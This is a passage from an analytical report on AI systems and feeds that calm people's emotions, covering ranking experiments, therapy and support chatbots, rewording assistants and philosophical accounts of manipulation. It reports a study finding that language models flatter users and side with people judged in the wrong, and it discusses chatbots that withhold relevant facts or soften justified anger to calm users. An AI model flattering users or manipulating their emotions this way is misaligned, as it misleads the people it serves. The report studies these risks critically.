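|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
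| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down posts with insults, threats, moral outrage and similar features | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the two parties | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political or social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
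| Add News | Inserted news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* |

The first two rows suggest that lowering outrage may matter. Moving constructive posts up had no clear effect on polarization by itself, but it did when hostile posts were also moved down. This may be because a few insulting posts can sour someone's view of the other party even among many thoughtful ones. That would fit the earlier experiment on X, which only moved hostile posts down.

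But the evidence is weak. Stray and colleagues point out that these two rankers' results are not statistically distinguishable. The second ranker penalized nine features at once, so even a clear difference would not show that outrage was the one that mattered. Add News reduced polarization by about as much without moving any hostile posts down, so lowering outrage isn't the only way to reduce it.

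Add News also shows that reducing polarization needn't make a feed more pleasant. It had the largest estimated effect on polarization, but it also worsened people's reported experiences the most. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that bad news upsets people. The ranker that moved hostile posts down had no clear effect on experiences, which is a point in its favour.

### How a ranker would treat the father's post

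The ranker that lowered hostile posts started with the average of each post's scores for six good qualities, including personal stories and reasoning. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, produced these scores. The ranker then subtracted a sixth of the post's score for fearmongering, an eighteenth of its score for moral outrage, and various fractions of its scores for seven other features. It defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people or organisations that seem to violate the ethical standards of the post's author.

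The father's accusation that the managers knowingly poisoned his children fits this definition well. Suppose the software gave his post 1 for moral outrage, 1 for telling a personal story, and 0 for everything else. The post would gain 0.17 and lose 0.06, for a total of 0.11, and would rank above a bland post with a score of zero. If the software also gave it 1 for fearmongering, which Jigsaw defined as deliberately arousing fear or alarm about an issue, its total would fall to −0.06, below the bland post. A true warning about contaminated water could easily look like an attempt to alarm people, since warnings are partly meant to do that.

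Other rankers could hide the post regardless of how angry it was. Diverse Approval replaced every post it identified as about political or social issues. From mid-November 2024 it also filtered local politics out of the replacements, because its designers wanted posts that would interest people across the country. In the water case, a resident with this ranker might see posts about national politics instead of her neighbours' posts about the water. The study measured political knowledge with national and international headlines, so it would have missed this loss.

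### Changing conflict without ending it

Stray and colleagues recognise that shifting people's political attitudes raises ethical questions. They reply that their goal is to make destructive conflict constructive, "not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus". They draw on the practice of conflict resolution and on agonistic democratic theory, which treats conflict between political opponents as a normal part of democracy.

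This is a reasonable defence of their aim. People can dislike their opponents less and still argue with them, campaign against them and vote them out. The researchers chose outcomes that fit this aim, such as dislike of the other party, empathy with it and support for violence, and did not count agreement as a success. Before the election they asked some participants how interested they were in the campaign and found no significant change, though the result was too imprecise to rule out a change.

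It is harder to show that the rankers achieved their aim. Polarization fell slightly, but empathy with the other party did not change significantly, and none of the main outcomes measured whether people argued better or kept pressing their complaints. A feed could reduce hostility by helping opponents understand each other or by making people pay less attention to their disagreements, and either could produce the same change on a feeling thermometer.

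The defence also fits some conflicts better than others. Democrats and Republicans often have exaggerated ideas of each other's views, and Challenging Stereotypes was designed to correct these ideas. In the water case, the managers did supply the residents with contaminated water, so the residents' anger does not come from a misunderstanding. Whether it should be lowered depends partly on whether it is justified.

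### How long the effects last

Stray's participants had used the new rankers for several months by the last survey. Stray and colleagues cite industry research that found users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so the small drop in polarization probably isn't just a reaction to novelty. It may last as long as a platform keeps the ranker running. The study does not show whether the drop would survive a return to the old feed. The experiment on X doesn't show this either, because the researchers surveyed people only a day after their feeds went back to normal.

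Earlier research had given little reason to expect any effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. In separate experiments, they put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. The changes did not measurably affect polarization, even though the chronological feeds substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced how much they used the platforms.

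Those results do not contradict the newer ones, because a chronological feed shows the latest posts from the accounts someone follows, however angry those posts are. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, which may be why they found an effect where the Meta studies did not.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected polarization or well-being.

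The difference may arise because ranking affects whom people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they would still see posts from those accounts if they returned to a chronological feed. This could explain why the Meta researchers found no political effects when they turned ranking off, since it had already shaped whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond.

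If the explanation is right, temporary calming could have lasting effects too. Suppose a resident who is organising the campaign against the utility writes angry posts. While the platform ranks them low, fewer people discover and follow her account. When the platform sets λ back to zero a month later, her new posts carry no penalty, but she has a smaller audience than she would have had. Nobody has tested this for a feed designed to lower anger, but the possibility is a reason to measure whom people follow as well as how they feel.

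### From volunteers to a whole platform

Browser extensions have made much of this research possible. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, explains that testing a platform's features usually requires the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. With an extension, they need only the consent of the people whose feeds they change.

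The method has practical limits. Neither of the two re-ranking experiments could change feeds in mobile apps, though most people use social media mainly on their phones. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, warns that limited access to a platform's models and to the posts it could have shown restricts what outside studies can establish. Stray's team also had to screen more than 250,000 people to find its 9,386 participants, and those willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months may be more trusting than most.

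A harder problem is that these experiments change the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stay the same. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials work well for outcomes that depend on separate individuals, but poorly for outcomes that arise from how people interact, such as a society's polarization. If a platform changed every feed, people would see different posts from their friends, and people who write for large audiences would have new incentives.

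Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits. Less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians would have more reason to be constructive if that won them readers. This is plausible, but writers might also learn which words the software penalises and express the same contempt more politely. People might also respond differently to a platform that calmed everyone if they found out about it. Participants in these studies had agreed to have their feeds changed, so we can infer little from their reactions about how users would feel if they discovered that a company had changed their feeds secretly.

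Some harms could also appear only when everyone's feed changes. Suppose the platform first tests its calmer ranking on 400 of the town's 40,000 residents. They see fewer angry posts about the water, including those announcing a council meeting, but neighbours with ordinary feeds tell them about the meeting. They attend at the same rate as everyone else, so the company concludes that calming people does not keep them from taking part in politics. It then changes all 40,000 feeds, and far fewer people see the next meeting announced and can tell their neighbours about it.

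## Chatbots that calm people

A chatbot, unlike a feed, can ask people what has happened and adapt its reply to the answer. In trials, chatbots have relieved symptoms of depression and made political arguments between strangers more respectful. There is less evidence that people cope better once the conversations stop. Software is also still often wrong about who needs calming.

### How a chatbot chooses a reply

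Once a chatbot has estimated what someone feels, it has to choose how to change that feeling. Quan and colleagues published the rule their everyday support chatbot uses to choose, which depends on how intense the emotion is and how much control the person has over its cause.

| | High control | Low control |
|---|---|---|
| Mild emotion | Change the situation, for example by starting with the easiest part of a task | See the situation differently |
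| Intense emotion | Turn attention elsewhere, for example by taking a snack break | Calm the body, for example by breathing slowly |

These are only starting points. If the event is still to come, the chatbot favours practical steps; if it is over, it favours reinterpretation or relaxation. The chatbot asks about the situation, then acknowledges the emotion, and only then suggests something. The system also sets the pace, pitch and pauses of the chatbot's voice, and an animated on-screen figure pulses more slowly when the aim is to calm the user.

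How much control someone has over a problem can be hard to judge, because it may depend on whether other people act too. One resident of the town cannot dismiss the utility's managers, so a chatbot talking to her alone would probably class the problem as out of her control and, if she was very upset, suggest slow breathing. Ten thousand residents acting together might well get the managers dismissed. A system that advised each resident separately could suggest slow breathing to all ten thousand, and the advice would seem reasonable in each case.

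On a nine-point scale, users' ratings of how pleasant they felt rose by an average of 0.5 points over a session, and by 1.9 points in sessions they began anxious. The study had no comparison group, and people who feel unusually bad tend to feel better before long anyway. After the conversations, the system's estimates of users' arousal were about 1.1 points lower than users' own ratings. A company relying on those estimates would think users were calmer than they were, and would overestimate how well the chatbot worked.

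OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the user's fear, explains that no aircraft can do this, and asks the user to name things they can see, touch and hear, which redirects their attention. It then suggests slow breathing, explains that stress can make people see threatening patterns, and recommends talking to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line.

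This reply suits someone whose fear has no basis. But a resident who writes that the water company has been poisoning her family and hiding it could look deluded to a chatbot with no access to the news. If she is right, the same reply would be wrong about the facts and would send her to a psychiatrist when she needs a water test.

### Feeling better now and coping better later

*Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (Brännström and Nieves, 2026) turns two aims from psychology into rules that software can check. Hedonic emotion regulation aims to increase pleasant emotions and reduce unpleasant ones. Utilitarian emotion regulation, which is unrelated to the moral theory, allows an unpleasant emotion now if it will help the person later. For example, a student may be better off staying worried until she has revised for her exam.

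In their model, an emotion depends on four judgements: how important the matter is, how attainable the person's goal seems, who or what is responsible, and how much control the person has. The person can hold themselves, someone else or circumstances responsible, or be undecided. The other three judgements can each be low, undecided or high, so there are 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 possible states. A person is angry if an important goal seems out of reach, they hold someone else responsible, and they feel they have a lot of control. A person is sad if an important goal seems out of reach, they hold circumstances responsible, and they feel they have little control.

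The software predicts how each action would change these judgements, and rejects any sequence of actions that would break a rule. These are the main rules:

| Judgement | Hedonic rules | Utilitarian rules |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | May rise only if the goal seems attainable | May change only to high |
| Attainability of the goal | May not fall | May fall if the matter is important |
| Responsibility | No separate rule | May shift only to oneself or to circumstances |
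| Control | May not become high while the goal seems out of reach | May change only to high |

Suppose a resident believes the contamination was an accident and nothing can be done about it. In this model, she is sad. If a chatbot told her about the utility's emails, she would probably become angry, because she would learn that the managers were responsible and might feel able to act. The hedonic rules prevent this because they don't let her sense of control become high while a remedy still seems out of reach. The utilitarian rules let her feel more in control, but they don't let responsibility shift to another person. If the software correctly predicted her reaction, neither set of rules would allow the chatbot to tell her what happened.

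Brännström and Nieves offer these rules as a case study, and designers could write others. They also cite research suggesting that anger can be useful because it gives people a greater sense of control. But if a company adopted the utilitarian rules because it wanted the best for residents in the long run, it would stop its chatbot from helping them blame anyone else, perhaps without realising it.

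The rules also apply only to the software's model of the person. If a chatbot mistakes a furious man for a mildly irritated one, every step can obey the rules and still have the wrong effect.

Coping better later often involves other people. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 young American adults to imagine how chatbots should help in situations such as a quarrel with a parent or roommate. Several of the roles participants described involved preparing for a conversation with someone else. One participant had used AI to find wording that would not provoke a particular person, and to plan how to leave the conversation if it went badly. In another situation, the chatbot's role was to teach skills so that the user would need it less over time.

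This is a small study of what people want, so it doesn't show that such chatbots work. It does suggest holding them to a higher standard than immediate relief. The chatbot that got the woman to sleep at two in the morning really helped her. To help her cope, it might also offer to draft questions for the clinic, or suggest that she talk to a neighbour whose children drank the same water.

### Rewording an argument

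*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in October 2022 in which 1,574 people discussed American gun laws online, each with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model. At every second turn, the assistant offered three alternatives to the message the person had just written. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was worded more politely. The person could send any of these, edit the message or keep the original.

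People accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. When the assistant made at least one suggestion, the user's partner rated the conversation's quality about 4 percentage points higher than people in pairs without the assistant did. These partners were also 2.5 points more willing to respect their political opponents in general, or about 6 points more if the conversation lasted long enough for all four planned suggestions. The assistant's users also became more respectful, but they did not rate the conversation better. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants nearly three months later.

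The assistant did not change anyone's view of gun laws. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that software can improve a conversation without manipulating people towards an opinion. But a message can lose some of its meaning without changing anyone's opinion. To check whether rewording had changed the content, the researchers grouped messages by topic and found that the mix of topics was the same. This test would not detect the loss of the father's accusation in the water case, because his message and the assistant's gentler version are both about the water supply.

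The setting also matters. Two citizens who disagree about gun laws have usually not wronged each other, so each can sincerely acknowledge that the other's view is legitimate. The father has no reason to acknowledge this about the view of managers who knew what was in the water.

Other assistants try to make people think before sharing. Suzuki and Inaba tested their pop-up windows on 400 X users in Japan, using invented false posts about conflict between men and women or between generations. The table shows how many of the users who had said they would share a false post still intended to after seeing each window.

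| Window | Still intended to share |
|---|---|
| Suggested adding a comment, as X's own window had | 77.9% |
| Showed the emotions in the post and warned that it might be meant to provoke them | 69.8% |
| Showed the emotions in the post and invited the user to imagine followers smiling | 66.3% |

Only the window about smiling followers did significantly better than X's version. The participants answered a questionnaire and did not share anything. For each false post, between 6 and 21 per cent had said they would share it, so these percentages also come from a small part of the sample.

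The windows may not have worked by calming people. The typical intensity of their emotions fell only from 7 to 6 on a ten-point scale, and even among those whose emotions weakened after the window about followers, fewer than half decided not to share. Suzuki and Inaba suggest that people may have worried about making their followers uncomfortable, which would also be a reason not to share true bad news. The researchers showed the windows only with false posts, so we don't know how many true warnings the windows would stop people from sharing.

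In newer experiments, people discuss politics with a chatbot instead of with each other. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that polarization fell when people talked to a chatbot that spoke for their own party but disagreed with them, or spoke for the other party but agreed with them. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own view of a political issue, either with a chatbot or alone in an essay. The chatbots were not consistently better than the essays at improving attitudes to the other side. Some of the benefit of a civil argument may come from thinking the issue through, which people can do without an AI system.

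### Softening an angry voice

In 2024 the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank announced that it was developing software to protect call-centre workers from angry callers. The software softens the tone of a caller's voice but doesn't change the words.

Here the software regulates the worker's emotions, and she may be very glad of it. Listening to people shout all day is exhausting, and she is rarely to blame for their complaints. The caller stays just as angry. But the software protects her by altering how he expresses himself, and he may not know this.

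The caller could hardly complain if the worker turned down her headset or told herself that he was probably just frightened, so he doesn't seem to have a right to have his anger upset her. He has a stronger claim to be understood, and his tone may convey urgency that his words do not. Suppose a mother rings the water utility, shouting, because her son has been sick since breakfast. If the software makes her sound calm, the worker may put her in the ordinary queue.

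Anger can also affect what callers get. Expressing anger encourages the other side to compromise when people are negotiating a new deal but provokes retaliation in a dispute, according to earlier research summarised in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also collected 2,025 simulated disputes about a basketball shirt, in which 19 per cent of participants failed to reach an agreement. This rose to 33 per cent in the quarter of conversations with the most frustration and fell to 6 per cent in the quarter with the least.

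Frustration may have prevented agreement or resulted from the lack of it. If anger does prevent agreement, softening it could help callers as well as workers. But if a company gives refunds mainly to customers who sound furious, making everyone sound calm will save the company money at those customers' expense.

A fairer system might soften the caller's voice while showing the worker on a screen how angry the caller is. The company could also tell callers at the start that it uses the system. The worker would then know about the anger without the strain of hearing it, provided that the software measured anger accurately. When Rakshit and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to score the anger in their written disputes, its scores correlated with participants' reports of frustration at 0.54, compared with 0.29 for an older model. Even at 0.54, the software would mislabel many callers.

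### A trial of a therapy chatbot

Some of the best evidence that a chatbot can relieve distress for more than a few minutes comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed by researchers at Dartmouth College. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults who had depression or an anxiety disorder, or who had or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

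In all three groups, Therabot's users improved more than the people on the waiting list after both four and eight weeks. Those who tried it sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours using it. They rated their working relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) highlights a 51 per cent average reduction in symptoms among users with depression. That figure compares users' symptoms with their own at the start of the trial, and people with depression often improve somewhat without treatment. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 7.9 points among users and 4.2 points among people on the waiting list. About half of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without the chatbot, but the rest is still a large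 benefit.

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because the people on it know they are not getting help yet. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future trials also give the control group something to do. If participants in that group spent six hours writing in a journal, for instance, researchers could separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of regular attention to one's problems.

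Staff also supervised Therabot during the trial. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. This was manageable with 106 users, but at the same rate, a company with a million users would need about 140,000 safety interventions over a similar period. The rate would be lower among people without a diagnosis, but a company that released such a chatbot without staff supervision would be releasing something the trial did not test.

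### Weeks of company

Many people with no diagnosis talk to chatbots for company. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily conversation with a chatbot. On most days they were also less lonely than the control group. But the control group became less lonely over the week too, so taking part in a study may explain some of the change.

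*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

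People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let participants decide how long to use it, so this does not show that heavy use made them lonely. Lonely people may have talked to it more. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

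Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we cannot learn from it whether they would have been less lonely without one. It still gives companies a reason to consider more than how people feel at the end of a conversation. A chatbot could cheer someone up every evening for a month while they gradually stopped calling their friends.

### When comfort becomes flattery

Acknowledging a person's feelings is a standard way to calm them, but it can easily turn into telling them they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Newer models may flatter people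 less.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or challenged them. On seven-point scales, those with the flattering chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75 per cent after a challenge.

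Participants still trusted the flattering chatbots more, rated their replies as better, and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use them again. This last result is fairly weak evidence of dependence, since wanting to return after one conversation is not the same as relying on a chatbot. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the challenging chatbot making people more willing to apologise.

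Even so, the results are a good reason not to judge a calming chatbot by its users' ratings. A company that trained its chatbot to please angry people might make them angrier, because the chatbot could learn to agree that everyone else was at fault. Making the chatbot sound less friendly would probably not help. Cheng and colleagues compared warm replies with machine-like ones and found no difference in how much people thought they were in the right.

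In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone most readers thought was in the wrong. The residents, by contrast, are right about the managers, so a chatbot that agrees with them is giving them accurate information. Distinguishing accurate agreement from flattery requires information about what the managers did, which the chatbot can't get from how upset the residents are.

### Moving distressed users to another model

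In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intent, 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, these shares came to 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly.

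More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies to such users. The company estimated that the updated model fell short of its guidelines 65 to 80 per cent less often. But clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Even a model that followed the guidelines perfectly would therefore often give a reply that a clinician thought was wrong.

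Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) that OpenAI had also begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI says these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, which is a strong argument for switching models if someone is in danger.

In September 2025, some paying users who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was silently switching them to another model when their messages were merely emotional. They felt that the company was treating adults like children. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. This is weak disclosure, because people have to suspect a switch before they will ask.

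The company could address the secrecy by showing users a notice whenever it changes the model. It would be harder to answer users who object to the system changing their emotions at all. The strength of that objection depends partly on how many of the people whose emotions it changes are really in danger.

### Counting false alarms

Suppose a company screens a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15 per cent) are in acute distress. Its software detects 95 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). These accuracy figures are invented and probably higher than real software would achieve.

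| | In acute distress | Not in acute distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12.5 per cent of the people the software flags are in acute distress, because a 1 per cent error rate produces many mistakes when applied to almost a million people. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. To get no more false alarms than true ones, the software would have to correctly leave unflagged about 99.86 per cent of the people who are not in acute distress.

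Seven false alarms for every true one may still be acceptable, depending on what the company does next. If B is the average benefit to a person in distress and C is the average cost to someone flagged by mistake, flagging does more good than harm when

1,425 × B > 9,985 × C

or when B is more than about seven times C. Displaying a crisis line's number passes this test easily, since it might save a life and costs other users a moment's irritation. Sending the police to people's homes might well fail it. Switching to a more cautious model falls somewhere in between. It does little harm to someone who wants a recipe, but more to someone who is trying to talk about a bereavement and keeps getting advice to see a professional.

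If the software's errors were independent from week to week, about 41 per cent of users who were never in acute distress would get at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the software would probably repeatedly and mistakenly flag the same people, such as crime novelists, people with a dark sense of humour, and people who normally write more dramatically than the software was designed for.

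A public crisis makes false alarms more common. If all 40,000 residents of the town used the chatbot in an ordinary week, 60 would be in acute distress, and the software would detect 57 of them and raise 399 false alarms. In the week that the utility's emails come out, thousands of people write about poison, sick children and how much they hate the managers. Suppose that the number in acute distress triples to 180, and the software now wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It would detect 171 of the 180 and raise 3,982 false alarms. About 96 per cent of the people it flagged would be having an ordinary reaction to alarming news, and many of them would be asking the chatbot what to do about the water.

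## Whether well-meant calming is manipulation

Even if a system never mistook ordinary worry for acute distress, a critic could still object that it manipulates the people it calms. Here is one way to put the objection as an argument:

1. These systems change people's emotions without engaging their reasons.
2. Changing people's emotions without engaging their reasons is manipulation.
3. Manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them.
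4. So these systems wrong the people they calm.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows, however kind the companies are. But "manipulation" must mean the same thing in both premises that use it, and philosophers disagree about what it means. They generally agree that it is neither rational persuasion, such as showing someone evidence, nor coercion, such as threatening them. Many kinds of influence are neither, including flattery, guilt trips, advertising and lullabies. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantially revised 2026) surveys more than a dozen attempts to say which of these count as manipulation.

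### Reasons for feeling calmer

A system engages someone's reasons when it gives her something relevant to whether she should feel as she does. Telling a frightened swimmer that the fin she sees belongs to a dolphin gives her a reason to be less afraid, whereas secretly giving her a sedative calms her without engaging her reasons.

The chatbot in the water case does both. When it points out that the woman can do nothing more until the clinic opens, it gives her a good reason to stop going over the problem tonight. The breathing exercise gives her no reason to think her daughter is any safer, but she has a reason to do it, because she wants to sleep and knows the exercise is meant to help with that. So she uses her judgement in deciding to do the exercise, even though it doesn't calm her by appealing to that judgement.

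The forum assistant offers the father a gentler sentence without arguing that it is better. He can compare the two versions and reject the new one, though he is too tired to think about it much. His neighbours see only the version he posts, so they can't make that comparison.

The platform hides some of the residents' reasons for anger without giving them any reason to be less angry. They may reason well about what they still see, but the platform has chosen that evidence. Someone who sees two posts about the water instead of twenty may sensibly conclude that her neighbours aren't very worried.

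The claim that these systems don't engage people's reasons is therefore true of silent ranking and only partly true of the other two. Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* describes two theories of how emotions relate to moral judgement. On one, a moral judgement is an emotion, and people think of reasons for it afterwards. On the other, emotions draw people's attention to what they value, so a resident who stops being angry may stop noticing that the managers did something she cares about. On either theory, a company that can change what people feel can also change what they decide, which makes it hard to defend silent ranking on the grounds that emotions aren't a form of reasoning.

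A person can also manipulate someone using only true statements and sound arguments, which Breakey (2023) calls "rational manipulation" in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* In one example, Anna deliberately avoids mentioning some facts about fetal development while discussing abortion with Bob. She accepts the facts but thinks they would lead him to a mistaken conclusion. This counts as rational manipulation because she is trying to persuade Bob of something she sincerely believes, she withholds true information that he would probably consider relevant, and he has no strong reason to expect her to withhold it.

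A chatbot could do the same. Suppose it knows that another child on the woman's street went into hospital that evening. It judges, perhaps correctly, that this doesn't change what she should do tonight, and doesn't mention the child so that she will agree to rest. Everything it tells her is true, but it is still manipulating her in Breakey's sense. Breakey makes exceptions for people who have too little time to cover everything, and for people such as lawyers, whom everyone expects to give one side. Neither exception fits a chatbot well, since it has enough time and its users may well expect it to tell them what it knows. The platform falls outside Breakey's definition because it isn't arguing for anything.

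### Bypassing reason

On the simplest definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason by working through psychological mechanisms that can produce behaviour without deliberation. The usual example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes the audience want a Coke. Under a strict reading, hardly anything is manipulation. Nagging and guilt trips don't qualify, because their targets still think about what to do. None of the three systems in the town qualifies either. Residents with calmer feeds, for example, still decide for themselves whether to go to the council meeting.

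A looser definition of manipulation includes any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's thinking. This is close to the critic's second premise, and it covers both silent ranking and the breathing exercise. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking that teach smokers nothing new, and dressing up for a job interview.

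People can also manipulate each other using nothing but good reasons. The original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin. James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, and he knows that Jacques thinks life would be meaningless without God. James gives Jacques rational arguments that God does not exist. Jacques follows the arguments, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. If this is manipulation, then manipulators don't have to bypass anyone's reason, and a company can't prove that its chatbot isn't manipulative just by showing that the chatbot reasons with people.

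Some newer definitions concern reasoning that is damaged rather than absent. Under Massimo Renzo's definition, manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. This describes James well. It would also describe the platform if the company meant residents to neglect reasons they had for acting, but the company could reply that it meant only to prevent an assault. It is also unclear which reasons matter. The residents have reason both to sleep and to hold the managers to account, and a calmer feed may help with one at the expense of the other.

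### Trickery and pressure

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate, and should make things stand out only as much as they matter to the situation. Lying is manipulation on this definition, and so is tempting someone to break a fast.

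In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Peter would naturally be a little sad. But Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. Paul is manipulating Peter by encouraging an emotion that doesn't suit what happened. The forum assistant may instead weaken anger that is justified when it replaces the father's accusation with a statement that he is worried. If he comes to feel only worried about people who knowingly poisoned his children, his emotion no longer suits what they did.

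By this definition, giving someone a fitting emotion also isn't manipulation, even by non-rational means. If a friend describes starving children in vivid detail to make you as sad as their suffering warrants, Noggle would not call it manipulation. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can calm someone whose fear is much greater than the danger without manipulating them, whether by giving evidence or by guiding them through slow breathing. The woman in the water case is a little different, because her fear for her daughter is reasonable. But at two in the morning it keeps her attention on a problem she can't do anything about, so a chatbot that quiets the fear until the clinic opens need not make her emotions less appropriate.

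People often disagree about which emotions are appropriate. Noggle judges whether someone is a manipulator by what that person believes is appropriate. He models this on lying, since if I tell you something I believe is false, I have lied even if it turns out to be true. A later part of this report considers when anger is appropriate.

Noggle's definition has an odd result for the platform. Suppose two companies lower residents' anger by the same amount, but one thinks the residents are overreacting, while the other thinks their anger is justified but fears that someone will get hurt. On this definition, only the second company, which sympathises with the residents, is manipulating them. Noggle accepts results like this. In his example, a racist who sincerely believes in the fears he stirs up isn't manipulating anyone, but what he does may be worse than manipulation. We could similarly criticise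 the dismissive company for its contempt without calling it manipulative.

Jason Hanna would avoid the problem by asking whether the resulting emotion is objectively faulty. By that test, both companies would be manipulating the residents if the anger really is justified. But someone would have to work out how angry the residents ought to be.

Nagging is a counterexample to any definition of manipulation based on trickery. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times doesn't give her parents a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, but most people would call her behavior manipulative. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him.

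The forum assistant puts slight pressure on the father if he has to deal with a suggestion before he can post, and more if the suggestion keeps coming back. The platform puts no pressure on anyone, since people can't feel pushed by a post they never saw. But manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. In *Othello*, Iago uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, without needing to pressure him. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several.

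In a 2025 book, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by getting people to make mistakes, a definition meant to cover both trickery and pressure. Believing something false is a mistake, and so is giving in to pressure against your own better judgement. If the father thinks his accusation should stand but accepts the gentler sentence because he is tired, he makes the second kind of mistake. By this definition, an assistant whose designers were counting on tired people to give in would be manipulative, even though it hides nothing. But it isn't clear that pressure always works by causing mistakes. The patient may sensibly decide that taking the drug is worth it for a good relationship with his doctor.

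### Hidden influence

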